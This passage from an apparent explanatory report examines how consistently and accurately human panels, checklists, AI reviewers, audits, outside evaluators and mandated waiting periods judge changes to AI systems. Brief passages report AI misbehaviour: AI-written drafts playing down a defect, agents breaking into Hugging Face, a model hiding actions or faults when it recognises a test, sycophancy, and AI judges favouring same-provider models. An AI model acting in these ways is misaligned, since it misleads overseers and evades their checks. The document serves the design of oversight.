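| 25% | 38% | 53% | 68% | 25% |

A correlation of 0.8 between two human panels would be very good. If reviewers agreed as little as the psychiatrists did, each panel would need about eleven people to reach it. Even then, the second panel would approve more than half of the changes the first had blocked.

Raw agreement would hide almost all of this. If the two panels with a correlation of 0.58 judged 4,000 changes, each would block 120. They would block the same 30 and approve the same 3,790, so they would agree on 3,820, or 95.5%. Panels that blocked 3% at random would agree on 94.2%, and panels with a correlation of 0.8 would agree on 96.7%. Between random blocking and a correlation of 0.8, raw agreement rises by less than three percentage points, while the share of one panel's blocks that the other repeats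 rises from 3% to 45%. Approvals are also a poor test of consistency, because a second panel would repeat 98% of them in the main example.

Arbuzov applied the same formula to NeurIPS and came close to the measured results. For 2021 it predicts that one committee would reject about 49% of the papers the other accepted, and the actual figure was 50.6%. The acceptance rate was 23%, however, and the formula may be less accurate for rarer verdicts. Beygelzimer and colleagues found overlaps of only 11% to 13% for conference talks and ethics flags, each involving about 3% of papers. These overlaps suggest that the one-in-four figure could be too high, although the counts were tiny and the choices did not depend only on a paper's overall score.

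The estimate could also be too low. A bell curve thins out smoothly, so the worst 3% of changes are only slightly worse than the next few. Real changes may include some that are far worse than all the others. If 80 of each panel's 120 blocks were violations so plain that both panels always caught them, at least two-thirds of the changes one panel blocked would also be blocked by the other.

The model also assumes that the panels do not talk to each other and are equally strict. If one blocks 3% of changes and the other 10%, with a correlation of 0.58, the stricter panel will block about half of the changes the lenient panel blocks, while the lenient panel will block only 15% of those the stricter panel blocks. A developer could easily mistake this difference in strictness for a difference in skill. The figures also do not measure accuracy, because the model does not specify which changes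 are harmful.

### What happens when the human gates are removed

An inconsistent gate can still be useful if it stops some harm. Jarmak points out that reports of how much code passes through human gates do not show whether the gates changed any verdict. An experiment that removes the gates can show whether they did.

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, did so with an AI system that does social science research. In the full system, a person must approve the research question, the method and the final paper, and fixed code prepares the data and runs the statistics. The researchers switched the approval steps and the fixed code on and off separately, with 20 runs for each combination. Experts then checked the results for critical defects.

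| Failed runs | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| With fixed code | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Without fixed code | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Removing the gates from the full system raised its failure rate from 20% to 35%, a difference of only three runs. If the gates had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 failed without them, a gap that chance would produce about one time in ten. The experiment makes it somewhat more likely that such gates help, but it doesn't show how much.

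The main experiment had a far more striking result, with failures in 16% of the full system's runs and 72% of an unconstrained system's. But the unconstrained system lacked both the gates and the fixed code, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the gates.

The way Zhu and colleagues counted failures also favours gates. They counted a run as failed if the system approved or passed on research with a critical defect, so a gatekeeper who approved nothing would have had a perfect record. A fair test would also count the sound studies that the gates blocked. The experiment did not measure how long gatekeepers spent on each decision or how often they would have disagreed with each other.

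One run shows how people and tests can work together. The system was studying how a Chinese health insurance scheme affected inflammation, and a standard statistical check showed that the comparison was invalid. Early AI-written drafts played down the problem, but it was still on record at the last gate, where the person responsible refused to approve the study.

### How much depends on the assumed reviewer

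Plans for using AI agents often assume that a person will catch what the agent gets wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how much depends on that assumption. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 medical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The setup accepts answers in which the system is confident and sends the rest to a person:

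overall reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy)

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right, but didn't measure their accuracy. No arrangement could then be more than 90% reliable, because the answers accepted without review were less accurate than that. When they lowered the assumption to 80%, the highest reliability target any arrangement could meet without sending every case to a person was 77.5%. The average share of cases needing review, across all the systems and targets, rose from 53% to 76%.

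They also calculated how often reviewers would have to be right for each system to meet a target of 76%. The answer was 66% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 89% with GPT-5.6-Luna. Real reviewers might be right less often than they are on ordinary cases, because the system sends them the cases that are hardest for it.

These decisions are about single patients, so the percentages do not carry over to changes to AI systems. But how many harmful changes get through still depends on how many the reviewers catch. A developer might estimate that its tests catch 80% of harmful changes and its reviewers catch 90% of the rest, so that 2% get through. If the reviewers really catch only 30% of the rest, 14% get through, seven times the estimate.

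### Clear violations, borderline changes and novel risks

The human evidence applies better to some kinds of AI changes than to others, so a single figure for how consistently people decide whether to approve them would be misleading.

We can be fairly confident that panels will agree on most clear violations, such as an update that exceeds a written limit on harmful answers, provided that somebody checks the change against the rule. People agree closely on definite questions about AI behaviour, and automatic tests give every reviewer the same facts. But reviewers who are busy or used to approving can miss even obvious violations. Thirteen of 16 ethics boards approved consent forms that lacked elements on a written list, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

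Panels will probably often disagree about whether to block borderline changes in behaviour, such as a model becoming slightly more flattering or more willing to discuss dangerous subjects. If each panel blocks between 3% and 10% of such changes, and the panels' scores correlate at between 0.3 and 0.58, a second panel will block roughly a tenth to two-fifths of the changes the first panel blocked. We can be fairly confident that disagreement will be common, because peer review and the studies of AI behaviour both suggest it. We should be no more than moderately confident in the range, since nobody has yet had two panels judge the same set of real AI changes.

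Agreement between panels is hardest to predict when a change carries novel risks. If no reviewer thinks of a risk, all the panels will approve the change and appear consistent. If one reviewer raises it, the panels may reach different decisions, because there is no agreed standard and little evidence to settle it. Older approval processes provide no useful figure for how often either would happen, so any estimate deserves low confidence.

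## Ways to make approval decisions more reliable

No single remedy fixes every kind of error at an approval gate, so a developer needs to know which errors occur at its gate before choosing a remedy. Adding reviewers makes verdicts more consistent but does not remove any bias they share. Adding a second gate stops more harmful changes but also blocks more harmless ones.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Error it leaves | Main cost |
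|---|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Individuals' chance errors | Errors the reviewers share | Reviewers' time |
| A second gate | False approvals | Faults that both gates miss | More false rejections |
| A checklist | Faults that only some reviewers notice | Faults missing from the list | Keeping the list up to date |
| AI reviewers | Lapses of attention | Errors the models share | Expert checks of the AI's verdicts |
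| An audit | None directly, but it shows which errors are common | Kinds of fault nobody thought to test | About a tenth more reviewing |
| Outside assessors | Bias shared by a company's staff | Anything the company hides or ignores | Staff time and confidentiality |
| A waiting period | Faults that take weeks to appear | Faults nobody looks for during the wait | Delay |

Stopping rules, fresh decision-makers and an "unresolved" verdict for thin evidence can work alongside any of these.

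### More reviewers

How much a larger panel helps depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer's estimate of a change's risk contains an error with variance s², and the errors of any two reviewers correlate at r. The average of k reviewers' estimates then has an error variance of

s² [r + (1 − r)/k]

Only the part after the plus sign shrinks as the panel grows. If r is 0, ten reviewers cut the variance to a tenth of s². If r is 0.5, even a thousand reviewers leave half of it. The panel removes error only as well as a smaller number of independent reviewers would:

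effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Arbuzov calculates that twelve reviewers whose training is so similar that their biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent reviewers. Their chance errors are unrelated, so averaging still reduces those to 0.29 of the size of one reviewer's. The panel would repeat its own verdicts much more often than one reviewer would, but it would be almost as biased. Three reviewers whose biases correlate at only 0.2 would remove bias about as well as 2.1 independent ones. A developer whose reviewers share a bias should therefore look for people with a different background, such as someone who handles users' complaints, before adding more reviewers like those it has.

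If chance error is the main problem, adding a few reviewers makes decisions considerably more reliable. Single journal reviewers had a mean reliability of 0.34 in the studies that Bornmann and colleagues combined, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.61 for the average of three. That prediction may be slightly too high, because the NeurIPS committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55 to 0.59.

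Each additional reviewer improves decisions less than the one before. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) simulated a conference with reviews about as noisy as those at NeurIPS. Going from three reviews to eight raised the expert time per paper from 6 hours to 16, and raised the chance of acceptance for a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% from 74% to 90%. But the chance that one of the very best papers got a talk rose only from 37% to 43%, because the chairs who choose the talks also make errors. Similarly, if one executive makes the final decision about a change to an AI system, a larger panel of advisers will not remove that executive's errors.

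Adding reviewers only where they could change the decision takes less expert time. Arbuzov and colleagues propose having readers rank short summaries first, then giving full reviews only to the top-ranked papers. In their simulation, this method accepted 95.5% of the papers in the same band using a little over half of today's expert hours, though nobody has measured how well people judge such summaries.

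An approval gate could have two people review each change separately, with a third reviewing it only if they disagree. This always gives the same verdict as a majority of three, because a third reviewer could not outvote two who agree, even when both are wrong. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the first two will disagree on 32% of changes, so the average change needs 2.32 reviews instead of 3.

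### Two gates in a row

In the 1980s the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging fallible decision-makers. In a hierarchy, a project must pass every screen, while in a polyarchy it needs to pass only one. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but reject more good ones. For example, if two gates each catch 80% of harmful changes and block 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, requiring approval from both catches 96% of harmful changes but blocks 19% of harmless ones.

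| Arrangement | Harmful changes stopped | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | 80% | 10% |
| A change must pass both gates, whose errors are independent | 96% | 19% |
| A change must pass both gates, but 12% of harmful changes slip past both | 88% | 19% |
| A change needs to pass only one gate, and errors are independent | 64% | 1% |

If the two gates' errors are independent, a harmful change has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of passing both, and a harmless change has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance. Arbuzov points out that earlier models of this kind assumed independence. Real gates often miss the same faults, for instance because their reviewers rely on the same test results. If 12% of harmful changes pass both gates, the pair catches 88% of them rather than 96%.

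A developer could also catch more harmful changes by telling reviewers at a single gate to be stricter. Without becoming more skilled, those reviewers would have to block about 35% of harmless changes to stop 96% of harmful ones, so two independent gates are much better. But to stop 88% of harmful changes, they would have to block only about 17% of harmless ones, slightly fewer than the two overlapping gates do. A second gate that misses mostly the same faults may therefore achieve no more than telling reviewers to be stricter, while needing twice the staff.

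The second gate should use different reviewers and different evidence from the first, so that their errors are less alike. A reviewer who works at both gates brings the same bias to each. If reviewers at one gate judge test scores, those at the other might read transcripts of long working sessions, where Claude Mythos Preview's worst behaviour tended to appear. The second group should also record its verdict before it learns the first group's.

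Even if a second approval gate is independent of the first, its extra rejections can do more harm than good. Among 1,000 changes of which 20 are harmful, it would stop about three more harmful changes and block 88 more harmless ones.

### Checklists

Liu and colleagues, who showed that each NeurIPS reviewer raises few of a paper's faults, also tested a way to direct reviewers' attention. They used a language model to split past reviews into claims and kept those a reader could check against the paper. They then grouped these claims into 100 questions, such as whether the paper compares its method with good enough alternatives.

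The larger part of the trial used language models to simulate reviewers. Those without a checklist each focused on one group of issues, to imitate people's narrow attention. The standard for each of 30 NeurIPS papers was the average score from 49 such reviewers. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared distance from that standard.

| Simulated committee | No checklist | Official NeurIPS checklist | Checklist learned from past reviews |
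|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Four reviewers | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

For a committee of three reviewing NeurIPS papers, the learned checklist cut the error by 58%. A similar checklist for ICLR papers cut it by 21%. The NeurIPS figures imply that the checklist removed about four-fifths of the variation between reviewers but added a squared bias of about 0.06, which a larger committee could not reduce. Committees of about ten did equally well with or without the checklist. Very detailed checklists worked less well. With 2,000 questions, the error for four reviewers was 0.18.

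Liu and colleagues also asked 20 people to rank two sets of three NeurIPS papers. For one set, an AI model had already filled in the checklist. Judged against the conference's own order, the participants put 48% of pairs in the wrong order without the checklist and 22% with it. Random guessing would get 50% wrong, so these people could hardly judge the papers unaided, and experts might gain less from the checklist. The AI's answers may also have helped more than the checklist's questions did.

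A checklist can lead every reviewer to miss faults that aren't on it. If three reviewers each independently have a 20% chance of noticing an unusual fault, the chance that at least one does is 49%. If using a checklist cuts each reviewer's chance to 5%, the combined chance falls to 14%, and the panel will look more consistent because its members disagree less often. For example, a checklist based on OpenAI's past reviews would probably not have mentioned sycophancy in April 2025.

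Reviewers can reduce this risk by writing down their own concerns before they open the list, and the developer can add a question to the list whenever a fault gets through. Reviewers also have to check every item properly, which many ethics boards failed to do with consent forms.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers do not tire, and they can read every line of a long change. They can also be very consistent. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models from OpenAI and Google compare pairs of conference papers, then ranked the papers by each model's choices and accepted the top quarter. Pairs of models from the same company disagreed about fewer papers than the NeurIPS committees had, and so did many pairs from different companies. But some pairs from different companies agreed less than they would have by choosing at random.

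The comparison slightly favours the models, because they used the same scoring guide and each had to accept exactly 25% of papers. This meant that they couldn't disagree merely because one model was stricter than another. Their rankings broadly followed the conferences' decisions, which is some evidence that they were judging quality. But agreement between models doesn't prove that they are accurate, because models often make the same mistakes.

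Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often this happens. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong one time in eleven. By the same measure, panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the set of questions. Judging everyday sentences is a long way from judging a model update, but the result is a good reason not to treat nine approvals from AI reviewers as nine opinions.

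Using models from several developers helps less than one might hope. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes of copies of one small model, and mixed panels still fell short of what independent voting would achieve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. They overrated models weaker than themselves and, in some cases, models from the same provider. These errors are a particular concern when a developer uses its own model to review changes to that model's successor.

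Adding AI reviewers can make human approval much more reliable if they make different mistakes from people. In one experiment, people stopped 14% of the dangerous commands and Anthropic's automated check stopped 89%. Deciding when to let an AI reviewer approve changes alone is harder than deciding whether to add one alongside people.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, propose a statistical test for deciding when an AI can release work unchecked. Experts check a sample of the outputs the AI would release, and the organisation allows unchecked release only under rules that the sample shows to be safe enough. In a trial with questions about financial reports, the limit was a 5% error rate. As experts checked more answers, the share the AI could release alone rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules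 that released answers the AI itself scored highly either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers.

For a single rule fixed in advance, experts would have to check 59 approvals and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of approvals are wrong. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to check 299 and again find no errors. The guarantee also assumes that the AI reviewer stays the same, so a developer that upgrades it should repeat the test.

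### An audit of the gate

Developers could learn more about the reliability of their own approval decisions from a modest yearly audit than from any comparison with peer review. They would give some of the same changes to a second panel for its own verdict, plant faults to test whether reviewers catch them, and record what happens to changes after approval.

Suppose a developer reviews 4,000 changes a year and blocks 120 of them. If it sends a random 400 to a second panel, only about 12 will be changes the first panel blocked, which is too few to measure how often the second panel would also block them. With the same effort, it could send all 120 blocked changes and a random 280 of the approved ones.

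| Part of the audit | Extra reviews | Example result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second panel judges a random tenth of changes | 400 | Repeats 3 of 12 blocks (25%) | 5% to 57% |
| Second panel judges every blocked change and 280 approved ones | 400 | Repeats 30 of 120 blocks (25%) | 18% to 34% |
| Planted faults | 80 | Reviewers catch 64 of 80 (80%) | 70% to 88% |

The 280 approved changes show how often a second panel would block a change that the first approved. When calculating overall agreement, the developer must give these changes more weight, because they represent 3,880 approvals. The developer should mix the copies into the second panel's normal work and leave out the first panel's verdict. Reviewers who know they are taking part in an audit will be more careful, and a batch full of doubtful changes could make them stricter.

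Repeated reviews do not show which reviewers were right, so the audit also needs changes with known faults. The best source is probably the developer's own past bugs. For example, Anthropic could disguise the bug that made Claude Code forgetful and resubmit it. Eighty planted faults would make up about 2% of the queue, few enough for the test to resemble daily work. If the true catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, comparing two years' results would detect the drop about four times in five. The software must prevent a planted change from taking effect even if everyone approves it.

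The developer can also measure false rejections by resubmitting old changes that ran for a year without trouble. Planted cases of either kind measure only how reviewers handle familiar problems, so a high catch rate is little evidence that reviewers would catch a risk nobody has thought of.

For each approved change, someone should record whether staff later undid or repaired it, how much harm it did and who noticed the problem. These records can reveal unfamiliar faults, but not faults that nobody has noticed. Blocked changes usually have no such record, but the developer could try a random sample of the low-risk ones on staff accounts.

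The second panel and the planted faults are most useful together. If the second panel blocks few of the changes the first panel blocked, but reviewers catch most planted faults, the panels probably disagree about borderline changes, and clearer rules or a third reviewer may help. If the panels agree closely but miss many planted faults, they probably share a blind spot and need different reviewers or better evidence. The second panel's 400 reviews and the 80 planted faults would add 12% to the year's reviewing.

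### Outside assessors inside the companies

People outside a company are less likely to share its staff's bias, but until recently they saw little of its work and often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Outsiders also had limited freedom to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

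In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside assessors continuing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first arrangements that autumn.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six people from METR with employee-like access, and other evaluators such as SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
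| Access | Company laptops, offices and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes Anthropic's terms in more detail. Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models, among other categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

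OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or controls. They may publicly explain the limits of their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears to give much more restricted access than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

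Such access allowed METR to study how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the report without Anthropic's redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on commercial grounds but accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the report, but that Anthropic could still share it with the committee in confidence. Sharing it in confidence seems a reasonable compromise, because a second reader with the full report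 could check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the data.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and has no power that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. People with such ties may also share assumptions. If the errors of a company's reviewers and its assessors correlated at 0.6, the two groups together would count as only 1.25 independent groups.

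METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reporting despite its closeness to the company. The objection about power is harder to answer, because the assessors can investigate and publish, but the announcements do not give them a vote on whether a change goes ahead. They can make approval decisions more accurate only if the company, its customers or a government acts on their findings.

Giving evaluators access does not guarantee sound judgment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Apollo Research and Transluce are examining different subjects at OpenAI, so their reports will not show how often two outside teams would reach the same conclusion. OpenAI could find out by giving both teams the same question.

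### A wait before the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legally required pause of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. He opposes a general pause in AI development. His plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. White describes the required pause as a "speed limit on recursive self-improvement", meant to keep people involved as AI takes over more of the work.

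Waiting gives reviewers time to find rare behaviour before it can affect the next model. Suppose a model hides its actions in one in every 100,000 interactions, and its developer can run 5,000 realistic tests a day. The chance of seeing at least one case is about 5% after a day and 95% after 60 days. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed behaviour that staff saw over the following weeks. But waiting alone will not reveal a fault that the tests cannot trigger or that the model hides whenever it recognises a test. Before the wait begins, the developer should therefore decide which tests to run and which results would extend it.

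The delay could hold back a lot of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, it makes as much progress in 60 to 90 days as it used to make in four to six months. Not all of that progress would be lost, because staff could keep working with older models, but useful products would arrive later and developers not covered by the law could catch up. Faster progress is also a reason to wait, because without a delay reviewers have less and less time to study each model before it shapes the next one.

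David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. Large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, and they have the most influence over how a law defines its terms. However, a wait that applies only to much stronger models would mainly delay the leading developers, including Anthropic, so the charge is more convincing against expensive duties that apply to every developer than against the wait.

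The definition of "much stronger" would matter a great deal. If the law compared each model only with the one before it, a developer could avoid the wait by advancing in small steps. Five successive 15% improvements on some measure would double the score. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait would close this loophole.
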